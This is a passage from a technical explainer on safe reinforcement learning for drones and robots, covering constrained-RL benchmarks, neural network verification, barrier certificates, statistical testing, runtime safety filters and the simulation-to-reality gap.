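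### Recent benchmark results

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods with unconstrained PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent ten times for 500 million steps. They counted a method as safe on a task if its mean cost was below 25, and the safe method with the highest return as the winner.

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe, of 24 | Wins |
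|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 17 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with a controller | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 |
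| PPOLag | Plain multiplier | 23 | 2 |

The plain multiplier met the limit most reliably, far more so than a fixed penalty, but it seldom gave the best return. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward more than loosening it to 35 raised the reward. Learning from camera images was harder, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy from them, even without a constraint.

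A policy counts as safe here if its average cost is within the limit. One that cost 0 in 99% of runs and 2,000 in the rest would pass with a mean cost of 20. Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, also limits expected cost, which puts stricter methods at a disadvantage. For example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its constraint at every step. On one of the benchmark's driving tasks, a version of its method with a fixed penalty either exceeded the expected-cost limit or lost most of its reward.

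### Violations during training

An agent whose final policy meets the limit may have exceeded it many times during training. The multiplier usually starts low, and the agent has to encounter hazards before it can learn to avoid them.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the methods exceeded the cost limit, on average, throughout training on the easiest version of each task. P3O learned fastest but had the largest excess on all but one task. When a humanoid robot had to run below a speed limit, P3O's mean cost was more than twice the cost limit. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the cost limit on that task, although all four methods met it by the end of training. On every task where either PPOLag or PPOPID exceeded the limit, PPOPID did so by less. None of the four exceeded the limit on two tasks where even unconstrained PPO finished within it.

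Even a method that never exceeds the limit can cause a lot of harm during training. Training for 500 million steps in runs of 1,000 steps takes 500,000 runs, so a limit of 25 units of cost per run permits 12.5 million units in total. Yang and colleagues trained for 3 million steps with a limit of 15, which permits 45,000 steps in hazardous areas. They found that more cautious settings of WCSAC led to fewer violations during training, but none prevented them entirely.

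*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the stricter goal of satisfying risk constraints during training as well as afterwards. Wagner and colleagues instead assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm. An operator who trained the drone on real flights would need some other protection, such as a shield that blocks dangerous actions.

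## Verifying a learned policy and guarding it at run time

Risk measures and cost limits influence what an agent learns. After training, an engineer can verify the finished policy by using a proof or a statistical test to check whether it has a stated property. The check uses only the policy and a model of its surroundings, so the result does not depend on the training objective.

A risk-neutral policy can pass verification when a risk-averse one fails. Suppose the property is "never fly over the school playground", and the dependable route A crosses the playground while route B does not. An agent that maximises CVaR at 5% flies A and fails. A risk-neutral agent flies B and passes, although it crashes on 1% of flights. If the property is instead "crash on at most 0.5% of flights", the results are reversed. The training objective matters only because it affects how often training produces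 a policy that passes.

### The conditions of a guarantee

A typical verified statement might be that, in the simulator, a drone starting anywhere within 2 m of the pad in gusts of up to 8 m/s stays at least 1 m from every building for ten minutes. The guarantee does not cover a flight that violates any of these conditions.

| Condition | In this example | A flight it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
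| Model | The simulator's equations of motion | A weak battery reduces the thrust |
| Starting region | Within 2 m of the pad | The operator hands over control 3 m away |
| Disturbances | Gusts of up to 8 m/s | A gust reaches 10 m/s |
| Horizon | Ten minutes | A headwind stretches the flight to twelve |
| Specification | At least 1 m from every building | The drone hits a power line |

The statement can describe disturbances with a bound or a probability distribution. A bound on gust strength covers every sequence of gusts within that limit, including the worst one. A distribution supports only a claim about how often the drone fails, and that failure rate is reliable only if the distribution matches the real weather.

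The guarantee also applies only to the exact policy the engineer checked. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) warn in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* that compressing a neural network after verification, for instance by removing connections or storing its weights with fewer digits, invalidates the guarantee. They therefore search for very small networks from the start and verify those.

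### Checking a neural network with a solver

Many policies are neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once we know which units are active and which output zero, the network is linear, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

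A solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the permitted range whose output breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is the drone's sideways drift in metres and the output is the strength of the correction. The property is that the output stays below 0.5 whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.4.

Each unit outputs at most 0.4, so a simple bound on the sum is 0.8, which is too loose to prove the property. The solver then splits the problem on the first unit. If that unit is active, x is at least zero, so the second unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 0.4. If the first unit outputs zero, the sum equals the second unit's output, which is also at most 0.4, so the property holds. It would not hold over the wider range of drifts from −1 to 1, and the solver would return a counterexample such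 as x = 0.5.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of splitting. Its solver temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch, and it splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In the paper's experiments, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest. The paper also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so any solver will probably take too long on some networks.

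Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the turn advisories by dynamic programming and stored them in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. Researchers built 45 small networks that approximate the table in less than 3 MB. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and it scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

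Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Six held on every network they tried.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
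| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification. The violation in the last row was a real error, since the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. The team said retraining would address it.

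Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on standard problems, including one on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The best tools combine bounding and splitting, as in the drift example, and run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

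But a tool's answer can be wrong. In the same track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. In the long term, the organisers want to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

A correct proof may also be about a slightly different network from the one on the drone. Most solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the hardware and software and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier tested.

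That attack requires someone who knows the drone's hardware and wants to hide something. In a network that no one has tampered with, rounding usually matters only for inputs close to a decision boundary. Engineers can reduce the problem with fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known bound.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft move in between, so none of the properties rules out a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee must therefore include the system's dynamics.

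Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a guarantee for the 45 networks. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions in four steps.

1. It divides all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, into about 1.27 million small sets according to position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
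2. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It rounds those states to a grid, runs the networks on the rounded values, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain, which proves the set unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case it has found a complete path to a collision.

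The search found such paths within a minute, and the aircraft still collided when the team replayed the paths with the original, unrounded networks. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. The usual measure of these systems compares the number of collisions in many simulations with and without the system. Like expected return, this measure is an average, so it can improve even if the system causes some collisions itself, as Bak and Tran point out.

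The method proved that the version with rounding was safe when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It found another collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

The collisions count against the networks because they occurred under favourable assumptions, and a real system should at least be safe in ideal conditions. The proof is weaker evidence because the same assumptions exclude pilots who respond late and intruders that turn. It also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, and the networks were an early prototype.

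Many other tools work forwards from the starting region. They compute a set that contains every state the system could reach from there, and check whether it overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, the system is safe in the model. An overlap may be a false alarm, because the computed set is usually larger than the set of states the system can actually reach.

### Barrier certificates

Reachable sets usually cover a limited time, but a barrier certificate can establish safety without a time limit. The certificate is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state, is at least zero in every starting state, and never drops from zero or above to below zero in one step. By induction, a system that starts safely stays safe for as long as it runs, so the engineer has to check only single steps.

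Suppose the drone flies straight at a wall x metres away at v metres per second. It can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs v²/8 metres to stop, and it has to stay at least 1 m from the wall. Let h be the distance it has to spare:

h = x − v²/8 − 1.

Under full braking, h stays constant because each metre the drone travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre. So if h starts at zero or above, a controller that always brakes fully keeps it there. For a learned policy, a solver has to show that no state with h ≥ 0 leads to one with h < 0.

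Finding a suitable function is the hard part. One approach is to train a second neural network as the certificate and verify it together with the policy. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function, a related function that must decrease over time, so that the quadrotor also settles where it should. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with another small network that approximates them, which makes the problem easier for solvers but means that a proof applies to the approximation.

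### How many failure-free runs are enough

Statistical model checking tests a policy on random runs instead of proving a property. Let p be the unknown probability that a run violates the specification when its starting state and disturbances come from a stated distribution. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is greater than ε, this chance is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. To pass such a policy with probability at most δ, the engineer needs (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

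n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

With ε = δ = 1%, n is 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so the engineer needs 459 runs without a failure to state with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. This means that a policy that fails more often than that would pass the test less than once in 100 attempts, not that this particular policy has a 99% chance of being safe. If she decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, she needs 662 runs.

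For small ε, the formula gives about 4.6/ε runs at this confidence. Showing that the drone's failure probability is at most one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion runs without a failure, or about 88,000 years of flying at ten minutes per run. A computer that simulated 1,000 flights per second would finish in 53 days, but the result would apply to the simulator, and few simulators are accurate enough to support claims about one-in-a-billion events.

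In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build this kind of test into training. They start with a small region of states proven safe for a simplified model. They train a policy there and test it on random runs. If a run fails, they add its conditions to the training set and train again. If none fails, they enlarge the region and repeat, until they cannot verify a larger one.

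For a simulated quadrotor, the final region was 224 times the size of the one certified by mathematics alone, and for balancing a pole on a cart it was 6.14 times. If these figures compare volumes, as the method's objective suggests, both regions are about 57% wider in each direction, because the quadrotor has 12 state variables and the cart has four. In return for the larger region, the engineer accepts a small probability of failure. This team and Cao and colleagues both ran their verified policies on physical machines as well.

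The test also covers performance. It shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of runs either break a safety constraint or return less than a stated value. That value is a lower bound on the VaR of the return at level ε. The engineer can obtain this bound for any policy, including one trained only to maximise the mean. But like VaR, this bound does not measure how bad the worst runs are.

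Repeated testing weakens the result unless the engineer allows for it. If she tests, retrains and tests again until a policy passes, each unsafe candidate has up to a 1% chance of passing. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one passes can approach 10%. Setting δ to 0.1% in each round restores the original confidence and requires only 688 runs per round instead of 459.

Bak and Tran showed experimentally that a correct statistical guarantee can coexist with a known fault. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at different altitudes. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so at least 93 batches had none. From one of those clean batches, an engineer could correctly conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million such encounters end in a collision.

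The backward search nevertheless found collisions of this kind, including some at speeds where none of the 150 million simulations failed. Whether they matter depends on how closely real traffic resembles the random encounters in the simulations. Aircraft on fixed routes can repeat the same geometry every day, and if that geometry can lead to a collision, the simulated collision rate does not measure their risk.

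### Safeguards during operation

An engineer who cannot verify a policy can add a runtime safeguard, a separate component that checks the policy's actions and changes them when necessary. *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues) lists several advantages of this approach over building safety into the training objective: the safeguard is modular, it can ensure a stronger kind of safety, and it does not need to interact with the real system first.

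A shield is a list of permitted actions for each state, computed from a model. If every crash has a penalty of 1, with no discounting, the expected penalty of an action is the probability of a crash. Ordinary dynamic programming can then find the lowest crash probability the drone can still achieve after each action. The shield blocks every action for which this probability is above a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, it blocks route B, so even a risk-neutral agent has to fly route A.

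Such tables suit problems with few states. A grid with 100 points for each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables would have 10²⁴ entries. A predictive safety filter avoids the table by calculating at every step whether the quadrotor can remain safe after the proposed action. Lederer and colleagues note that this calculation can be too slow for systems that must react quickly.

With a control barrier function, the engineer prepares a function like h in advance, which replaces most of that calculation. At each step, the filter searches the actions that keep h at zero or above for the one closest to the policy's action. If the policy's action already keeps h at zero or above, the filter doesn't change it.

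In the Simplex design, a monitor switches control from the learned policy to a simple controller that engineers trust. The monitor must switch while the trusted controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers then need to verify only the trusted controller and the switching rule, however complicated the learned policy is.

### One intervention

The drone is 6 m from the wall and approaching at 6 m/s. Its stopping distance is 36/8 = 4.5 m, so it has h = 6 − 4.5 − 1 = 0.5 m to spare. The safeguard acts every 0.1 seconds. The learned policy now outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

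After 0.1 seconds of that, the drone would be 5.39 m from the wall at 6.2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 4.81 m. Its spare distance would be 5.39 − 4.81 − 1 = −0.42 m, so it could no longer stop in time to stay 1 m away. For a general acceleration u, the spare distance after the step is

h = −0.1 − 0.155u − 0.00125u²,

which is zero or more when u is about −0.65 or lower. The filter therefore replaces the acceleration of 2 m/s² with gentle braking at 0.65 m/s². That uses up the spare distance, so from the next step onwards the filter has to brake fully, and the drone stops 1 m from the wall.

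To avoid such abrupt changes, control barrier functions usually also limit how fast h may shrink. If each step may use at most 20% of the spare distance, the filter brakes at 3.3 m/s² in the first step. A Simplex monitor would switch to the trusted controller immediately, because one more step of strong acceleration could make a safe stop impossible. The drone would then brake fully and stop 1.5 m from the wall.

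### Noise and the length of the flight

The drone in this example moves exactly as the model predicts. If random noise affects its motion, a filter may be able to guarantee only that each step keeps the drone within its safe region with probability at least 1 − δ. The guaranteed probability of staying there for K steps is then (1 − δ)ᴷ. If δ is 0.1% and the filter acts 50 times a second, the guarantee falls to 37% after 20 seconds. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof does not show it. Guaranteeing 99% over a ten-minute flight would require δ to be about one in three million.

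Lederer and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee safety indefinitely if the noise has no upper limit, because a large enough disturbance, such as a gust of wind, will eventually occur. If the engineer knows an upper limit on the noise, a guarantee for the whole operation is possible.

Designers of run-time safeguards also face the choice between a mean and a risk measure. Safety filters that allow for noise often rely on expected future cost, which can hide rare but severe failures, just as a limit on expected cost can. Lederer and colleagues replace the mean with a risk-sensitive condition and use reinforcement learning to train a backup policy solely for safety. They have tested the method only in simulation.

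### What a safeguard costs

A policy can come to rely on its safeguard. If the drone trains with the filter on, it can fly at walls at full speed and never crash, so nothing in its reward discourages this. The problem gets worse if the training program records the action the policy proposed instead of the one the drone carried out, because it then credits a dangerous action with a good result.

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of flights and the safeguard fails in 1% of the cases where it has to act. If these failures are independent, the drone crashes once in 10,000 flights. If the policy has learned to depend on the safeguard on every flight, the drone crashes once in 100, as often as on route B. To prevent this, the designer can subtract reward for each intervention and test the policy in simulation with the safeguard off. During operation, a rise in interventions is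 a useful warning.

The safeguard also depends on the accuracy of its model and sensors. In the wall example, it assumes braking at 4 m/s². If a heavy parcel reduces this to 3 m/s², the drone still receives the same commands, but after the first intervention it needs 5.9 m to stop and has only 5.4 m, so it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. The drone would also hit the wall if the brakes responded 0.2 seconds late, or if a sensor overestimated the distance by more than 1 m.

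Engineers can allow for such errors with larger margins, but these reduce performance. If the drone's sensor detects walls at 6 m, the original safeguard permits a speed of up to 6.3 m/s. A version that assumes braking at 3 m/s² and a sensor error of half a metre permits only 5.2 m/s. This limit is 18% lower and applies to every flight, including those with a light parcel and an accurate sensor. To choose the margin, the engineer needs to know how large the errors can be on the real machine, which she cannot learn from the simulator used to train the policy.

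## Why verified policies can fail on physical machines

Verification shows that a policy has a stated property in a particular model, but no physical machine matches its model exactly. Engineers call this mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the machine. A simulator error may not affect every policy. For example, if the simulated landing pad has too much grip, a drone that always lands on grass still performs as expected.

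The performance gap compares two averages, so it can be zero even when the machine is more dangerous than its simulation. Suppose the simulated drone crashes on 0.5% of flights on route B and loses 212 points per crash, while the real one crashes on 1% and loses 100. The mean return is 10.88 in both cases, but the real drone crashes twice as often.

Training also tends to select policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. If 100 routes all have a true mean return of 10, and the simulator's estimate of each mean is off by a random error of about 1 point, the route that looks best will have a simulated mean of about 12.5, but the drone that flies it will average 10. Verifying that route in the same simulator repeats the error. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits a simulator's inaccuracies can endanger the robot and people near it.

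### Where the gap comes from

| Source | Usual simplification in the simulator | A case on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and contact | Rigid bodies that touch at points | Soft fingertips deform and the object slips |
| Delay | Commands take effect at once | At 6 m/s with a 50 ms delay, a drone is 30 cm past the position its policy is reacting to |
| Sensor error | Perfect or independently noisy readings | Satellite signals bounce off a building and shift every position reading the same way |
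| Actuator limits | One fixed maximum torque | A fast-spinning motor lacks the torque to complete a flip |
| Wear | New parts | A worn gearbox lets the motor turn slightly before the joint moves |
| Control frequency | The same fixed rate everywhere | A controller that is steady at 50 Hz oscillates at 100 Hz |
| Unmodelled surroundings | Still air | A fan brings down a quadrotor |
| Compression after verification | The full network | Rounded weights cancel a small correction |

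According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), errors in forces and motion are harder to eliminate than errors in a robot's geometry, because simulators only partially capture friction, deformation and play in the gears, and many simplify contact further to run faster. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, found that inaccurate contact physics and play in the transmission were among the main problems.

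Actuator limits matter most in violent movements. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the torque it can deliver drops as it speeds up. Suppose a motor's maximum torque falls linearly from 20 newton-metres at standstill to zero at 30 radians per second. At 20 radians per second, a simulator with separate limits on torque and speed still allows the full 20 newton-metres, but the real motor can deliver only 6.7. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) describes this problem for a one-legged robot that does front flips. A policy trained with separate limits learns to use combinations of torque and speed that the hardware can't produce, so the robot may take off wrongly and fail the flip.

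*OmniXtreme* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for very dynamic motions, includes the speed-dependent torque limit in the simulator. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) finds simplified motor limits acceptable at low to moderate speeds but too inaccurate for sustained high-speed running. A policy could therefore behave well in gentle tests and fail in an emergency manoeuvre. A low battery makes this worse by lowering the available torque further, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries.

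When measurements arrive late, running a controller faster can make a drone unstable. Suppose that at every step a policy reduces the drone's tilt by 80% of the measured value. Without delay, a tilt of 1° shrinks to 0.2° and then to 0.04°. If each measurement arrives 20 ms late, it is one step old at 50 Hz and two steps old at 100 Hz. At 50 Hz the drone rocks from side to side, but the swings die out. At 100 Hz it swings to 1.6° on the other side, then back to 2.2°, and the swings keep growing. A simulator without delay would not show this instability.

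Many simulators add independent random noise to each sensor reading. Averaging removes most of this noise. With independent errors of 1 m, the average of 100 readings is off by about 0.1 m. But if a reflected satellite signal shifts every reading by 1 m, the average is also off by 1 m. A policy trained on independent noise may have learned to rely on averaging, which doesn't remove an error shared by every reading.

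Safeguards can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that engineers often fit real robots with virtual walls, or with routines that slow the robot when communication fails, but leave both out of the simulator. The real robot is then subject to interventions that were not part of the policy's training.

Compression changes the policy rather than its surroundings. Say a drone's network computes its correction for a sideways drift x as 10.4x − 9.6x = 0.8x. If an engineer rounds both weights to whole numbers to save memory, the correction becomes 10x − 10x = 0 and the drone stops correcting its drift. Cao and colleagues plan to include low-precision weights in their search for small networks, so that the check applies to the rounded network.

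An engineer has to identify the kind of error before she can fix it. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends running the same commands in the simulator and on the hardware, then comparing the responses. If they differ, the model of the motion is wrong. Comparing sensor readings in matched states tests the sensor model. *Physical AI* also describes a gap in the objective, where a simulated robot may earn its reward for pushing a part to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Changing the simulator in response to such tests also changes the model used for verification, so the engineer has to repeat the verification.

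### A test on real hardware

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues published a direct comparison of verification results with behaviour on physical machines. They trained policies for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor that flies to a given point and hovers. For each machine, they trained one policy for every combination of four training methods, five network sizes and two control frequencies (50 and 100 Hz), or 80 policies in total.

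One method was soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, a form of constrained deep reinforcement learning. Another was an evolution strategy, which randomly changes a network's weights, scores each version on complete runs, and moves the weights towards the better versions. The other two methods trained a residual policy, in which the network only adds a correction to a fixed linear controller derived from an approximate model of the machine. One learned the correction by reinforcement learning and the other by evolution.

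The team then ran the statistical check described earlier on every policy, with an error of 1% and a confidence level of 99%. For the evolved policies, the check covered both safety and a minimum return, in a region of starting states that the team enlarged in stages. The policies trained by reinforcement learning had to pass only the safety check, in the smallest region. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed.

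| Method | Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Quadrotor, 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained deep RL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained deep RL, residual | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evolution | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Evolution, residual | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No quadrotor policy trained by reinforcement learning passed verification. The plain evolved policies failed only with the smallest networks, which had two hidden layers of two or four units. The evolved residual policies passed at every size and had the largest verified regions on the quadrotor. On a scale where 0% is the initial region and 100% is the largest region the constraints allow, they averaged 94% at 50 Hz and 87% at 100 Hz, compared with 82% and 86% for the plain evolved policies.

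The comparison puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage because it usually relies on far larger networks. Evolution also used much more computing power, taking more than ten hours on the quadrotor with up to 1,000 processor cores, while reinforcement learning took about three hours on one core. Still, the failures illustrate how little we can learn from an average. In a companion study, Curcio and colleagues found that several reinforcement learning methods reached similar average returns on the quadrotor, yet one broke a safety constraint in 5% of test runs and another, the one with a Lagrange multiplier, broke it in 48%.

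For the physical tests, Cao and colleagues chose the best verified policy from each method, giving equal weight to guaranteed return and the size of the verified region. On the cart-pole, they started the cart 28 cm from its target, as far away as the track allowed. The plain evolved policy steadied the pole at both 50 Hz and 100 Hz. The evolved residual policy oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and continuously at 100 Hz. The residual policy trained by reinforcement learning oscillated at both frequencies, more strongly at 100 Hz. The only plain reinforcement learning policy that had passed verification was severely unstable. A fixed delay in the hardware might explain why the higher frequency was worse.

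The quadrotor had to visit a series of points in an indoor cage. The plain evolved policy completed the course, but the residual policy, which had better verification results, crashed at both 50 and 100 Hz.

### Why the residual policies crashed

Bad luck is unlikely to explain two crashes in two flights, which would have had a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 if the 1% limit on failures had applied to the real quadrotor. The task differed from the verified one, which had a single target instead of a series. But the residual policy outperformed the plain evolved policy on the same course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the manufacturer had set up to resemble this quadrotor.

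Cao and colleagues blame the fixed linear controller, which relies on an approximate model and performs severely worse when the real machine differs from that model. The network learned to correct the controller's behavior in simulation. A network that controls the machine alone doesn't depend on such a controller. The Gazebo result fits this account, because the residual policy did well when the mismatch was small.

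In the companion study, Curcio and colleagues flew a linear controller built in the same way, without any network, on the same type of quadrotor at 50 Hz. It was slow, but it completed the course in still air and failed only when they switched on a powerful fan. So the crash at 50 Hz may not be due to a weak controller alone. The learned correction, tuned to fit the controller in simulation, may have made the combination worse than the controller by itself.

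Random noise during training helped but could not remove this fault. In the companion study, two evolved cart-pole policies had nearly identical guaranteed returns in simulation, 446 with training noise and 453 without. On the real machine, from 28 cm, the policy trained with noise settled in 85 steps and the other in 941. An engineer relying on the simulator would have had no reason to prefer the policy that settled about eleven times faster.

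That noise averaged zero, and the sensor noise was proportional to the reading. When the quadrotor hovers level and still, its tilt and speed readings are zero, so their noise disappears. Training therefore never included a tilt sensor that always reads 1° too high. Cao and colleagues similarly distinguish zero-mean noise, which made their policies more robust, from a built-in bias such as the linear controller, which can still invalidate the guarantee on the machine.

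The crashes also weaken the companion study's claim that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for real use. Curcio and colleagues compared early and final versions of the same kind of policy. The final versions had larger regions and performed better, both on the cart-pole and on a quadrotor simulated in Gazebo. In the October study, the policy with the larger region crashed. Region size may help an engineer compare versions of one design, but it is a poor guide for choosing between designs that depend on the model to different degrees.

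The physical evidence against the residual policy is much stronger than the evidence for the plain one. Two crashes are enough to reject a claimed failure rate of 1%, but one completed course proves little, since even a policy that crashed on 20% of flights would usually complete a single flight. The team would have needed 459 flights without a failure to make the same statistical claim about the real quadrotor as about the simulated one. They also tested only one policy per method at each frequency, on one quadrotor, so the results can't show how often evolved policies in general would succeed.

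### What risk aversion can repair

A risk-averse objective protects against some of these errors. Suppose the simulator gives route B a crash probability of 1%, but the true probability is 2%. Route A is better on average once that probability exceeds 1.8%. A risk-neutral agent trained in the simulator still flies B and earns an average of 9.76 per flight, when it would earn 10 on A.

An agent that maximises CVaR at 50% avoids this mistake. CVaR at level α scores route B as if its crashes were 1/α times as likely. At 50%, B scores 9.76, so the agent flies A. If an agent maximising CVaR at level α chooses B, then B has the higher mean for every true crash probability up to 1/α times the simulated one. That limit is twice the simulated probability at 50% and twenty times at 5%.

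| Crash probability in the simulator | Mean of B | CVaR of B at 50% | CVaR of B at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.88 | 9.76 | −10.4 |
| 0.1% | 11.89 | 11.78 | 9.76 |
| 0.01% | 11.99 | 11.98 | 11.78 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Route A scores 10 throughout. If the simulated crash probability is 0.01%, even the agent with α = 5% flies route B, which is the wrong choice if the true probability is 2%. If the simulator contains no crashes, route B scores 12 at every α, including in the worst case, so the agent chooses it whatever α is. CVaR likewise did not help the agent with no recorded crashes in the driving task.

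CVaR can only reweight outcomes that were possible in training, which is a severe limit for physical machines. If the simulator has no randomness and the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the resulting run had zero probability in training, so CVaR could not account for it. Adding random noise to the simulator gives a risk measure more outcomes to reweight. CVaR also leaves the size of each loss unchanged, so it offers no direct protection if a real crash causes ten times the loss of a simulated one.

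Small errors accumulate over long runs. If each step towards a crash is 10% more likely on the machine than in the simulator, a crash that takes 32 steps is 21 times as likely. Static CVaR at 5% covers only a factor of 20 over the whole run. Nested CVaR applies its factor at every step, so a level of about 91% covers the 10% error. An engineer worried mainly about a small, persistent error in the model therefore has a reason to prefer nested risk, even though its caution also accumulates.

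### Training over many simulators

The usual remedy for an inaccurate simulator is domain randomisation, in which the engineer trains one policy across many simulators, randomly varying quantities such as mass, friction and delay. Curcio and colleagues describe the policy as maximising expected return over these simulators. It is therefore risk-neutral about errors in the model, just as an ordinary agent is risk-neutral about gusts of wind.

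Suppose the drone trains in ten simulators. Route B has a crash probability of 0.5% in nine of them, but the tenth has stronger winds, which raise it to 5%. The average crash probability is 0.95%, which gives B a mean return of 10.94, so the agent flies B even though randomisation exposed it to the stronger winds. If the tenth simulator is the accurate one, the drone will earn only 6.4 per flight.

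An agent that maximises its return in the worst simulator flies A, as does one that maximises its average return over the worst two of the ten, where B averages 8.92. But the worst-case objective is fragile. If the engineer adds a simulator with a storm that brings down every drone on either route, both routes have a worst-case return of −100 and the agent has no basis for choosing. Curcio and colleagues note that very broad randomisation can also introduce such unsolvable cases in ordinary training, where they add noise and lower performance.

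At each iteration, their own evolution strategy selects the scenarios in which the current policy has the lowest return or the worst violations, and improves the policy on those. The reinforcement learning policies in both studies were trained with ordinary domain randomisation. Part of the difference in verification results may therefore come from optimising bad cases instead of an average, but the methods also search differently, and neither study separates the two effects.

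Another approach weights the possible models by how well they fit the data. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) starts with a probability distribution over transition probabilities and updates it as data arrive. It then applies an inner risk measure to chance events and an outer one to uncertainty about the model.

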